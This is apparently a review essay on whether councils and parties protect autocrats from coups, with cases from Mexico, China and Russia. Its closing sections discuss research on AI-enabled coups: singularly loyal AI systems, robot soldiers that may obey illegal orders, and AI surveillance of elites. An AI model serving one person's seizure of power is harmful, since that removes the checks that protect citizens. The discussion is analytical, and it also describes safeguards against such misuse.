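Rulers rarely make either change on its own. A ruler who closes a council often dismisses its members too, and one who hands over the defence ministry usually gives it to someone he already has reason to fear or trust.

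## Whether parties and legislatures protect rulers from coups

If institutions make a ruler's promises believable, his allies have less reason to overthrow him, so coups should be rarer where institutions exist. Researchers can't close one dictator's council while keeping the rest of his regime the same, so they compare many dictators. Boix and Svolik test the prediction with data on how long individual dictators stayed in office and how each lost it.

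Coups ended 68 of the 345 tenures with a legislature (20 per cent) and 114 of the 195 without one (58 per cent). Rulers with a legislature lasted 8.47 years on average, and those without one lasted 6.06. These figures imply about 2.3 coups per hundred years of rule with a legislature and 9.6 without one, a fourfold difference.

The difference is larger in Boix and Svolik's survival model, which estimates a sitting ruler's risk of losing office. In that model, a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth. If a ruler's risk is 8 per cent a year, he has a 43 per cent chance of going ten years without losing power in a coup, and cutting the risk to 1 per cent a year raises that chance to 90 per cent.

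The estimated effect on popular revolts is smaller. This fits a theory about allies better than it fits Gandhi and Przeworski's view that legislatures mainly deal with threats from society. But revolts remove so few rulers that any estimate for them is rough.

Average tenure differs much less than the risk of a coup. Rulers can leave office in other ways, and an institution may protect a ruler from coups but also require him to step down, as Mexico's ruling party eventually did.

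### Mexico's bargain of 1929

During the Mexican Revolution, which began in 1910, generals who raised their own troops became the main powers in the country. Army officers overthrew and killed President Francisco Madero in 1913. Venustiano Carranza, who became president in 1917, died in 1920 while fleeing a revolt led by Álvaro Obregón. In 1923, much of the army rose against Obregón. He survived and won a second term in 1928, but a Catholic militant shot him dead before he could take office.

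No surviving general could dominate the rest. Calles was the outgoing president, but he could not stay on because many of Obregón's followers suspected he was involved in the murder. Each regional strongman could still raise troops, but the others would oppose him if he seized the presidency. This balance made a bargain possible. The strongmen joined a national party that divided offices among them and chose the next president.

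The party did not bring peace at once. A group of generals rebelled in March 1929, the month the party was founded, and Calles needed about two months to defeat them. The first president to win an election as the party's candidate resigned in 1932, after Calles repeatedly overruled him. But from 1934 until the party lost the presidency in 2000, every president served exactly one six-year term.

Kim and Sudduth (2021), in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, credit the party leadership's control over nominations with sparing Mexico violent struggles within its elite. The weakening of the generals could also explain this. The earlier revolts had killed or exiled many generals with private followings, and since the mid-1920s the war ministry had been moving commanders around to loosen their hold on their troops. By the 1930s fewer men could have started a coup, with or without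 a party. But the balance of strength was not enough by itself to prevent violence, because rival strongmen had fought one another for most of the previous two decades.

### Which came first

Rulers with legislatures may last longer simply because a ruler has to last a while before he can set one up. Suppose 100 new rulers each face a 10 per cent risk of a coup every year, and all who survive five years open a legislature that has no effect on that risk. Coups remove 41 of them in the first five years and another 24 in the next five. After ten years, coups have ended all 41 reigns without a legislature but only 24 of the 59 with one, even though the yearly risk never changed.

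A survival model avoids this error if it counts the years before a ruler creates a parliament as years without one. The timing matters because many rulers create their institutions only after taking power. In *The Organizational Weapon*, Meng (2016) reports that 43 per cent of the African regimes that began with a coup between 1946 and 1999 founded a party afterwards. New military rulers also often close the existing parliament, and another coup is more likely soon after the last one. The lack of a parliament may therefore coincide with a higher risk of a coup without causing it.

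Secure rulers may also be more willing to open a parliament, since they have less to fear from it. This would make legislatures look more protective than they are. But Meng's evidence suggests that the bias can also be in the opposite direction. In her African data, leaders of independence movements and founders of parties, whom she considers hard to remove, were less likely to have a stable vice president or prime minister and less likely to write succession procedures into the constitution. If weak rulers are more likely to accept such limits, simply comparing rulers with and without them would understate the protection they provide.

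The direction of the bias probably depends on how much risk the institution poses to the ruler. A secure ruler can open a powerless parliament, but he has little reason to name a successor who could replace him. Secure rulers may therefore still account for much of the eightfold difference, despite Meng's result.

Rulers may also share power only when they expect it to be safe. In Paine's model, rulers refuse to share power when they fear it would arm their rivals. If real rulers do the same, those who share power will tend to be the ones for whom it is safe, and their low rate of coups would not show that sharing power would make other rulers safer.

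### Coups that replace the ruler and coups that end the regime

Kim and Sudduth look at individual years instead of whole reigns. For 118 autocracies between 1946 and 2010, they record whether anyone attempted a coup each year and whether the regime had a supporting party or a legislature.

They also separate two kinds of coup. In a *reshuffling coup*, members of the ruling coalition replace the ruler but keep the regime, as when Argentina's officers replaced one general with another in 1970. In a *regime-change coup*, the plotters remove the whole ruling group, as Libyan officers did when they overthrew the monarchy in 1969. They classify failed coups by what the plotters would have done had they won. Of the 310 attempts, 117 were reshuffling and 193 were regime-change coups.

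Rulers with a supporting party face about half the risk of a reshuffling coup attempt, 1.9 per cent a year instead of 3.9. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be 17 per cent instead of 33. The difference is similar for rulers with a legislature. Kim and Sudduth find no clear difference in the risk of regime-change coups with either institution.

Their explanation is that members of the ruling coalition can use a party or legislature to watch the ruler and influence his decisions, so they have less need for a coup. Plotters outside the coalition want positions that the regime reserves for others, so they gain nothing even if the ruler keeps every promise to his allies. For example, officers under a monarchy cannot join the royal family, and junior officers under a junta of generals may have little chance of joining it.

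The contrast fits Boix and Svolik's theory, which is about a ruler's own allies. It also limits how much the theory can explain, because 62 per cent of the attempts were regime-change coups.

However, the evidence that institutions make no difference to regime-change coups is weaker than it sounds. Kim and Sudduth count an effect as meaningful only if it removes at least 80 per cent of the average risk, so an institution that halved the risk could still count as negligible. Their estimate for parties is compatible with anything from about a 40 per cent cut in risk to about a 13 per cent rise. They also argue that parties deter outside plotters by mobilising popular support but provoke them by enriching insiders, and that these effects should roughly cancel out, but they do not measure them separately.

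The finding on reshuffling coups holds up better. Kim and Sudduth match years with an institution to years without one that are similar in national income, economic growth, population, the ruler's military background and time since the last coup attempt. In other models they compare each country with itself at different times and allow for the worldwide decline in coups after the Cold War. Institutions are associated with fewer reshuffling coups in all of these analyses. But Kim and Sudduth cannot match regimes on unmeasured factors, such as how far the high command already trusted the ruler before he founded a party, so the association is well established but does not prove cause.

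### Empty parties and empty parliaments

Researchers who record only whether a ruler had a party or legislature can credit these institutions with survival they did not cause. Stalin had both and died in office, so he counts as a success for both. McGovern distinguishes rulers whose allies don't want to remove them from rulers whose allies can't, and either kind may rule for decades without a coup.

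Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, tests a party's strength by whether it survives its founding leader's death or departure. Most ruling parties between 1946 and 2008 did not. A party that did not outlast its founder may still have restrained him while he ruled, but it could hardly have offered his allies secure careers after he was gone.

Kim and Sudduth repeat their analysis for particular kinds of party and legislature. Their estimates imply these changes in the odds of a coup attempt, compared with similar years without the institution:

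| Institution | Reshuffling coups | Regime-change coups |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant ruling party** | −48% | +1%* |
| **Party whose executive committee is independent of the ruler** | −76% | −27%* |
| **Party with local branches** | −52% | −26%* |
| **Party that began as a violent revolutionary movement** | −56%* | +22%* |
| **Legislature without opposition parties** | −66% | −11%* |
| **Legislature with elected opposition parties** | −22%* | −6%* |

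*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Legislatures that seat only the regime's own people are more clearly associated with fewer reshuffling coups than other legislatures are. This supports the idea that such legislatures help a ruler deal with his allies.

The 76 per cent figure for independent parties is the largest, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers classify a party as independent if its executive committee discusses alternative policies and its members disagree. Members are more likely to disagree openly when the ruler can't punish them for it, so the measure partly reflects how strong his allies are. Stalin's Politburo would have met the definition in the early 1920s but not in the late 1930s, although its formal rules were almost the same. The figure may therefore reflect the balance of power between ruler and allies as much as the effect of the party itself.

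Meng's dissertation measures party rules more directly, recording arrangements such as a vice president, a prime minister or a succession procedure in 37 African countries from 1960 to 2005. She finds no evidence that regimes with more of them were more stable or lasted longer. This counts against the view that such rules hold regimes together, but it does not directly contradict Kim and Sudduth. A regime can avoid reshuffling coups and still fall to outsiders, and many of these regimes may have adopted the rules because they were already weak.

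*Survival Through Strength* (2020) uses a different measure of party strength and argues that strong parties do help regimes survive. It attributes this to unity among the elite, links with civil society and control of local politics. The last two can protect a regime from its population whether or not the ruler keeps his promises to his allies.

Meng also compared the parties that led 34 African countries to independence. Those that had fought a war for it were no more institutionalised on most measures than those that had lobbied peacefully, but they were significantly more likely to have independent military structures. They also seem to have been much less vulnerable to coups. If so, their protection probably came from their armies rather than their party rules.

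### Whether information is what protects the ruler

Boix and Svolik's own explanation is that institutions let allies see what the regime earns. They look for signs of this in the quality of national statistics and the management of oil revenue. Both comparisons favour their theory, but the samples are small.

The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that published statistics may not reflect what a ruler's allies know. Governments also publish statistics for lenders, investors and aid donors, and a politburo can study accounts that the public never sees. Published figures may therefore improve even though the allies learn nothing new, or remain poor even though the allies know exactly how much money there is.

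The timing of coups would be a more direct test. If allies in regimes without institutions cannot tell whether they received less because of a bad year or because the ruler stole from them, they should rebel more often in bad years, and a legislature should make coups less likely in those years. Kim and Sudduth find no clear link between economic growth and reshuffling coups, but their result is an average over regimes with and without institutions. National income is also an imperfect measure of how much money a ruler has to share with his allies.

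Institutions could protect rulers by preventing coup attempts or by helping to defeat them. If they make allies trust the ruler, attempts should become rarer. When Kim and Sudduth combine both kinds of coup, a legislature lowers the odds of an attempt by only about 13 per cent, which is not statistically significant, but it is associated with significantly fewer successful coups. Boix and Svolik's figures count only rulers who actually fell, so some of the protection they find may come from defeating coups. A party with loyal crowds or its own militia could help do that without making the ruler keep any promise. But defeating coups cannot be the whole explanation, because attempts at reshuffling coups do become rarer.

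Kim and Sudduth illustrate the information argument with Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China. In the 1980s the Politburo Standing Committee began meeting weekly, and from 1987 the full Politburo met monthly. New rules required the general secretary to report to the Politburo on the Standing Committee's work. Kim and Sudduth cite scholars who credit these reforms with preventing any one person from accumulating power. Yet these bodies still existed when China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018 and when Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. No coup had removed him, but data on coups would not show whether this was because his colleagues trusted him or because they could no longer stop him.

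## What happened when rulers came to need their allies less

A ruler comes to need his allies less when something else supplies the money, force or information they used to provide. Boix and Svolik would then expect his institutions to stop working, because his allies could no longer punish him for ignoring those institutions. But a ruler might also use them to make himself less dependent on his allies, and the institutions could then survive the change and serve a different purpose. The order of events can help distinguish these two possibilities.

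### Exports and foreign patrons

Boix and Svolik could not directly measure how much power each ruler controlled without allies, so they looked at where his income and protection came from. A ruler whose income comes from a single export, such as copper, can guard a few mines with a small force and sell the output abroad. If his income comes from many farms, factories and traders, he needs many more people to keep producing and paying. Foreign support can also replace allies. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave friendly autocrats money, weapons and sometimes troops. When much of that aid ended around 1990, the rulers had to find more support at home.

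Boix and Svolik estimate how likely a ruler without a legislature was to create one in a given year:

| | Chance in one year | Chance within five years, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly diversified economy, 1950–1990** | 19.5% | 66% |
| **Single-export economy, 1950–1990** | 4.2% | 19% |
| **Highly diversified economy, after the Cold War** | 31.6% | 85% |
| **Single-export economy, after the Cold War** | 8.8% | 37% |

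Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but both have other explanations. In Gandhi and Przeworski's model, a dictator also makes more concessions when he needs many people's cooperation to generate income. A ruler with a diversified economy might therefore open a legislature for merchants and opposition politicians, whatever his generals wanted. After the Cold War, Western governments began to ask for elections and parliaments in return for aid, so a ruler may have opened a parliament to please a donor without having become more dependent on his allies.

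The results for oil also fit the theory poorly. A ruler with oil wells seems the clearest case of one who can fund his rule without allies, yet Boix and Svolik's oil measure mostly had no statistically significant effect. Oil money may have opposing effects, since it can pay for a private guard but also gives rivals more to fight over.

The end of the Cold War is evidence about rulers who came to need allies more. A ruler who opens a legislature when he needs support may not close it when the need passes. He may find it easier to keep the legislature and fill it with his own people, a change that would not appear in these figures.

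### Surveillance of citizens

Fear alone is a poor substitute for rewards, because frightened people hide what they think. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had assembled to cheer him. The crowd jeered, which visibly shocked him, and four days later he and his wife were executed.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, model a ruler's difficulty in knowing whether he is popular. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that he is. If he is unpopular, he still hears cheers 10 per cent of the time in a mild regime and 75 per cent of the time in a harsh one. When he hears cheers, the probability that he is popular is therefore 87 per cent in the mild regime but only 47 per cent in the harsh one. The harsh ruler must either pay to call out security forces he may not need or risk trusting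 the cheers. But his forces also cost less to call out because they are already on his payroll, so harsh rulers are not always less secure.

Digital surveillance could give a ruler information that citizens hide out of fear. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts with a dictator who cannot tell which citizens would join an uprising, so he has to buy off everyone with benefits that he cannot withhold from his enemies. Once he can identify the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu tests this by comparing Chinese counties as they acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Counties with surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more activists, and provided fewer public goods.

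This is the best direct evidence that a new technology led governments to replace co-optation with repression. Other studies find that surveillance also affects people who are never arrested. Xu later combined experiments with a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin port explosion. He concluded that digital surveillance discourages political participation and can spread quickly because people hardly resist it, according to a summary of his talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched.

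All of these studies are about citizens. The wider literature that *How Authoritarianism Transforms* reviews includes work on protest and on how long regimes last, but this work does not measure whether a ruler keeps his promises to ministers and generals, so any effect on them has to be inferred. A ruler who can stop protests early needs soldiers less to put them down, and so owes their officers less. He could also use the same tools to watch the officers, making it harder for them to plot in secret. But he would come to depend on whoever runs the system, which in China is still a large number of people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes a combination of digital technology and grassroots organisations, and dates the main expansion to the years after Xi took power in 2012.

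### China from Mao to Xi

In 1958 Mao Zedong governed China with men who had fought beside him for decades and had followings of their own in the party and the army. That year he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The failure weakened him, and by 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping, who ran the party's central office, were managing much of the daily government.

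Mao recovered by finding support outside the party leadership. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, calling on students to attack party officials and relying on the army under the defence minister, Lin Biao, to back him. Liu died in detention in 1969, and Deng lost his posts. The Politburo still existed, but Mao made the main decisions with a changing circle of favourites.

Boix and Svolik's account fits this case only loosely. Mao attacked collective leadership in 1966 to become strong again, not because he was already strong enough to ignore it, and he could do so because he had another source of force. He also still needed allies. The army gained so much influence that in 1969 the party named Lin as Mao's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, after what the party described as a failed coup.

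Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his senior commanders and the head of his guard helped arrest his widow and three of her associates. Many of the leaders who then took over had suffered in his purges, and none had his authority. They rebuilt collective leadership through regular meetings, retirement rules and a two-term limit for the president, which they wrote into the constitution in 1982. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, count the Chinese Communist Party among the few authoritarian organisations that have dealt with the problem of succession, because it rotated its leaders from 1976 to 2019.

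The rotation was not always orderly. Deng became the dominant leader without ever holding the top party post, and he and other veterans forced out two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989. The first planned handover came only in 2002, when Jiang Zemin made way for Hu Jintao as party leader, and Jiang kept command of the armed forces for two more years. Hu handed both the party leadership and the military command to Xi in 2012. The rules worked best under Jiang and Hu, who had no military record and had to govern with colleagues they had not chosen. This supports Boix and Svolik's view that such rules hold while no leader is much more powerful than the others.

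Xi changed that balance before he changed the rules. From his first months in office he pursued officials for corruption, and in 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police and the courts, to life in prison. The campaign also brought down two retired generals who had been the army's most senior officers. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. The limit had never applied to Xi's more powerful posts as head of the party and the armed forces, but every member of the elite could see that he removed it and nobody stopped him.

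Xi removed powerful rivals before he abolished the term limit, which is the order Boix and Svolik predict. But he removed them through an institution, the party's discipline commission. In Boix and Svolik's model, a council lets allies check what the ruler tells them. The commission instead let Xi investigate his allies and decide which findings to act on. Bribery was so common that any arrest could have been an honest attempt to clean up the party, so officials, like the allies in Svolik's model, found it hard to recognise a seizure of power.

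### The purge of the high command

The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had seven members after the party congress of 2022, including Xi as chairman. By early 2026 only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were still active. The other five included the army's most senior officer, Zhang Youxia, and two defence ministers or vice chairmen whom Xi himself had promoted.

 These two were Li Shangfu, the defence minister, and He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission, whom the party expelled in October 2025.

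Zhang Youxia was the least likely victim of Xi's purge. He joined the army in 1968 and fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, so his standing among officers did not come from Xi. Yet Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026) reports that he was also close to Xi, who kept him in office past the usual retirement age. Their families had known each other since the revolution, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*.

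In January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The legislature's standing committee removed them from the state commission in August, and the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives the official charges, which include forming cliques, disloyalty to the party and taking bribes for promotions. In late October the Central Committee, the body of several hundred senior officials that formally elects the Politburo, confirmed the decision. It also confirmed the expulsion of other civilian and military leaders, 33 in all according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026).

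The party's institutions thus kept working, and each body approved what the investigators had already decided. Only 279 of the 376 people elected to the Central Committee in 2022 attended the October meeting. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that, by the analyst Neil Thomas's calculation, this was the lowest attendance rate since Mao's time. Not all of the absentees were under investigation, but those who attended had good reason not to object.

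The case is a problem for Meng's argument that a powerful office protects its holder. Zhang was second only to Xi in the chain of command, but this formal access to the armed forces did not protect him. Meng could answer that Xi had already removed other members of the commission, and that a vice chairman whose chairman commands the army has less independence than a defence minister elsewhere.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Xi acted from strength or from fear. If the charges of forming cliques were true, Zhang may have been building a following that could have threatened Xi, and Xi was not yet an established autocrat in Svolik's sense. If the charges were false, Xi could discard a loyal ally without provoking a rebellion. Xi's colleagues knew little more than outsiders did, since the evidence came from investigators who answered to him. The one general left on the commission, Zhang Shengmin,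 had led the military's anti-corruption work, and the October meeting promoted him to the Politburo.

Xi's control has had several drawbacks. In August 2026, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that about 30 generals have come under investigation since 2023 and another nine have disappeared from public view. Analysts quoted in UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* think political reliability now counts for more than combat experience. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military quoted in Business Standard, expects daily operations and modernisation to continue regardless. A war would test the military harder, and China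 has not fought one for decades.

Fear has not made civilian officials do what Xi wants either. In the first nine months of 2026 the authorities punished 680,000 people, 105 of them at provincial or ministerial level or above, according to Global Times' *Former China Eastern Airlines chairman Liu Shaoyong sentenced to 14 years*. Yet in a speech published in a party journal that October, Xi complained that officials carried out some of his directives wrongly or not at all, ABC Color reports. Myerson would expect this, since people with little to gain from loyal service will avoid initiative. The party has also lost the orderly succession it had begun to establish, since Xi is 73 and has no visible successor.

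Xi can evidently do without any particular general, and he has left seats on the commission empty, but he still needs officers to command the troops. He has to promise something to the replacements for those he removed, who know what happened to their predecessors.

### Putin and the cost of loyal advisers

A ruler who no longer fears his allies' troops may still depend on what they know. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) starts from this dependence and uses the term *degenerate autocracy* for a regime that becomes more repressive and makes worse decisions at the same time. Egorov and Sonin classify their model as one of authoritarian control, but add that a ruler who relies on a subordinate's private information is in effect sharing power with him.

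In the model, a ruler is vulnerable to a challenger in some years and safe in others, but he can't tell which. He can take burdensome precautions or carry on as usual, but if he carries on in a vulnerable year, he falls. He therefore appoints an adviser to warn him. But an adviser who sees danger may say nothing, because the challenger would reward him after winning. If the danger turns out to be false, the ruler survives, discovers what the adviser hid and punishes him.

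An able adviser is more likely to betray the ruler because he can be more confident that the betrayal will succeed. If his judgement is right with probability θ, he hides the danger only if the challenger's reward is larger than

*w* + (*w* + π)(1 − *q*)(1 − θ)/(*q*θ)

where *w* is his wage, π is the punishment and *q* is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one year in five, the wage is 1, the punishment is 9 and precautions cost the ruler 7. The challenger's reward varies, with an average of 10 (and an exponential distribution, in which large rewards are rarer than small ones). The ruler can choose between two advisers:

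| | Adviser who is right 90% of the time | Adviser who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the danger he sees is real** | 69% | 50% |
| **Reward that would make him hide it** | 5.4 | 11 |
| **Chance that the ruler falls** | 12% | 9% |
| **Chance that the ruler takes needless precautions** | 3% | 11% |
| **Ruler's expected loss if falling costs him 20** | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| **Ruler's expected loss if falling costs him 50** | 7.0 | 6.2 |

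A ruler who can expect a quiet retirement does slightly better with the more able adviser, but a ruler who expects prison or death does better with the less able adviser, even though he will then make the wrong decision in 20 per cent of years instead of 16.

Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. If he kills his defeated opponents, he can expect fewer challenges for a while, but he also gains a reputation for killing. Whoever defeats him will be afraid to let him live, since he might return to power and kill again. Because he has more to lose, he chooses advisers for loyalty and hears less of the truth. If every leader expects his successor to kill him whatever he does, he has no reason to spare anyone, so the killing continues. Under some conditions, Egorov and Sonin's model has another equilibrium, in which leaders spare each other and defeated politicians can come back.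 They mention Deng Xiaoping as an example of such a return.

A council helps the ruler because, when he has two advisers, neither can be sure that the other will join in a betrayal. Each therefore needs a larger reward to risk it, so the ruler can more safely appoint abler people. In Myerson's court, by contrast, the captains' ability to act together protects them from the ruler.

Egorov and Sonin argue that Putin's Russia fits their account. Over his years in power, he came to rely more on old personal connections and less on professional officials. He gave high government posts to low-ranking security officers and to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion of February 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support it. His Security Council still met, but its members could not have used it to stop him. Three days before the invasion,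 Russian television showed him calling on them one by one to endorse his policy towards eastern Ukraine, and rebuking the head of foreign intelligence for a hesitant answer.

The model explains the choice of advisers better than it explains the invasion. In the table, the less able adviser makes the ruler's fall less likely, and the mistakes he adds are needless precautions. This holds throughout the model, because a ruler with more to lose will choose an adviser who makes losing less likely. The invasion looks more like a reckless gamble, unless it counts as a precaution against a threat Putin imagined. Egorov and Sonin reply that people chosen for loyalty will also give bad advice when the ruler's survival is not directly at stake. That is plausible, but the model does not include such decisions.

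Other explanations fit the same events. Putin may have had nobody left who could refuse him, which is how theories of personal rule explain such mistakes. Egorov and Sonin see their theory as complementing these. They also cite research showing that autocrats tend to pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule, which both explanations would predict. Democratic leaders misjudge wars too, and Egorov and Sonin mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

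Russia is also a weak test of Boix and Svolik's argument, because it had no equivalent of China's collective leadership to break down. In his first years as president, Putin brought the main television networks under control, jailed the country's richest businessman and ended the direct election of regional governors, while rising oil prices gave him more money to spend. As in China, the ruling party and other institutions stayed in place and served the ruler after power had shifted toward him. In 2020 the parliament and the ruling party helped Putin change the constitution so that he could remain in office until 2036.

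The war then made Putin more dependent on armed men. Almost a million Russians left the country in its first two years, according to Egorov and Sonin, and the army suffered heavy losses. Putin relied increasingly on Wagner, a private force led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman and former Kremlin caterer. In June 2023 Prigozhin turned his troops against the military leadership, seized the military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow that met little resistance. He called it off in return for a promise that he could move to Belarus without being prosecuted. Two months later he died when his plane crashed north of Moscow, and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

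## Whether AI would make human allies dispensable

Xi could remove any general he chose, and Putin could fill high offices with former bodyguards, but both still needed people to command troops and carry out orders. Allies become *dispensable* only when their withdrawal or rebellion would no longer endanger the ruler. AI could make allies dispensable without taking over all their work. A ruler might keep thousands of human officers without fearing them, because his machines could defeat them. But automating almost everything might still leave him vulnerable to the few people who keep the machines running.

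### The case that one person could rule through machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) was written for Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society. Like Svolik, whom it cites, the paper starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse a leader's orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to depose Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

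Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it possible to replace such people with *singularly loyal* systems, which obey one person or a small group. Engineers could build this loyalty in, whereas a ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human supporters.

They expect this to happen through steps that look reasonable at the time. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The designers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Some of the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

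Once such a leader had seized power, he could replace even the closest allies who had helped him. The ruler in Myerson's model needs his captains whenever a new challenger arrives, but a ruler with a reliable machine army might never need them again.

Much of *AI-Enabled Coups* is about how someone could seize power in a democracy. Davidson and colleagues note that an autocrat already in power could use many of the same methods to strengthen his hold.

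Hadshar has since argued that power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she said that today's checks and balances developed over centuries for people working at human speed, and that a small group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. She imagines a United States that still holds elections, in which AI systems run by a few technology companies help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by offering better handouts, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

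Stalin's Politburo is a precedent for institutions that formally survive but stop working. Hadshar's argument adds a new reason this could happen. A council's members might keep meeting, see honest accounts and trust one another completely, but they could do nothing with what they learned if the ruler needed nothing from them.

These forecasts concern AI systems that do not yet exist. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, public administration, cyberattack and weapons development, and that can also do physical work. In April 2025 they considered existing AI far too limited to help much in a coup. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving, she would not be very worried about an extreme concentration of power. The heads of several AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years. Davidson and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey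 of AI researchers in which the median forecast for such systems ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how they were defined.

AI has improved quickly since April 2025, especially at programming and other work on a computer. But allies do many things for a ruler, and machines are much closer to doing some of them than others.

### Fighting

In a crisis, officers can send their troops to fight for a ruler, and they can keep those troops from joining the other side. The second is often enough to decide a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have seized power when the rest of the army stood aside. A ruler would therefore need only a guard of machines that could defeat the few units likely to move against him, not a replacement for his whole army. Davidson and colleagues suggest that he might build this guard by abusing the rules for buying weapons. In Boix and Svolik's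 terms, the guard would increase the share of power that he controls without allies.

A machine guard would have to distinguish troops coming to rescue the ruler from troops coming to arrest him, even though both sides in a coup wear the same uniform, use the same radios and know the same buildings. It would also have to keep working while the army's signallers tried to jam it, and hold the capital for days without help from mechanics who might have changed sides.

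The war in Ukraine has shown that drones can do a lot of fighting but need many people to run them. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, staffed by people who fly, repair and supply them. By 2025 some drones could complete the last part of an attack without a radio link, after a pilot had chosen the target. Such drones are still far from being able to defend a government on their own, and by late 2026 no army had replaced its soldiers with machines.

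Machines can take over a soldier's judgement before they take over his job, though. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments and police forces have used, mostly from evidence examined in mid-2025. One is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants as targets. It had an error margin of about 10 per cent. The army said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports the paper cites, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man.

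Those analysts and the crews who carried out the strikes could still have refused, as the Alpha unit did. But people who approve a machine's choice every 20 seconds have little time to form an objection. A ruler might get much of the benefit of obedient machines even while people formally make every decision.

Whether a machine army frees a ruler from his officers also depends on how its designers arrange the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues propose limiting each human officer to a small group of autonomous weapons, or requiring several people to approve any large operation. They also suggest a remote off-switch that would work even if the AI malfunctioned. Their proposals are meant for democracies, but the same arrangements would preserve an autocrat's need for allies. A general who must approve every deployment in the capital can still bargain with the ruler, even if he commands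 no soldiers. An autocrat who could choose the arrangement would therefore keep sole control of the weapons.

### Policing and watching the elite

A secret police force needs many people. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and many more part-time informers. A secret police chief also becomes dangerous to the ruler, because he knows everyone's secrets, including the ruler's. An AI system that replaced him would have to follow what people say and whom they meet, judge what they intend, and report to the ruler alone.

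Machines have come closest to replacing people in surveillance, at least of ordinary citizens. In Xinjiang, Chinese police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data on Uyghurs' movements, communications, health and electricity use. Moscow introduced a facial recognition system, Sfera, to let passengers pay for the metro. By 2022, Sania and colleagues report, the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also described being arrested ahead of major holidays, when no protest was under way.

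Neither system needed especially advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform uses sophisticated image recognition to collect data, but it applies simple rules to flag people for detention. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments can use AI for repression without highly capable models, so a ruler does not have to wait for the technology that Davidson and colleagues describe. Police in both places still have to make the arrests, and officials in Xinjiang also enter reports on residents' religious practices by hand.

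Ministers and generals are harder to watch than metro passengers. There are few of them, they know how the state conducts surveillance, and some of them help to run it. Plots against the ruler are also rare, so even an accurate system can flag more loyal officers than plotters. Suppose that 10 of a ruler's 1,000 senior officers are plotting, and that a system judges each officer correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will flag 9 plotters and 99 loyal officers. If the ruler arrests them all, he loses about a tenth of his officers and frightens the rest. To have the cases investigated first, he needs investigators he can trust.

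A system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would flag about 10 plotters and only one loyal officer. That would greatly help the ruler, but he could hardly find out whether his system was that accurate. An arrested officer will deny everything, whether or not he is guilty, and can no longer show that he would have stayed loyal. The ruler would have to trust what the system's builders told him about its accuracy.

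### Administration

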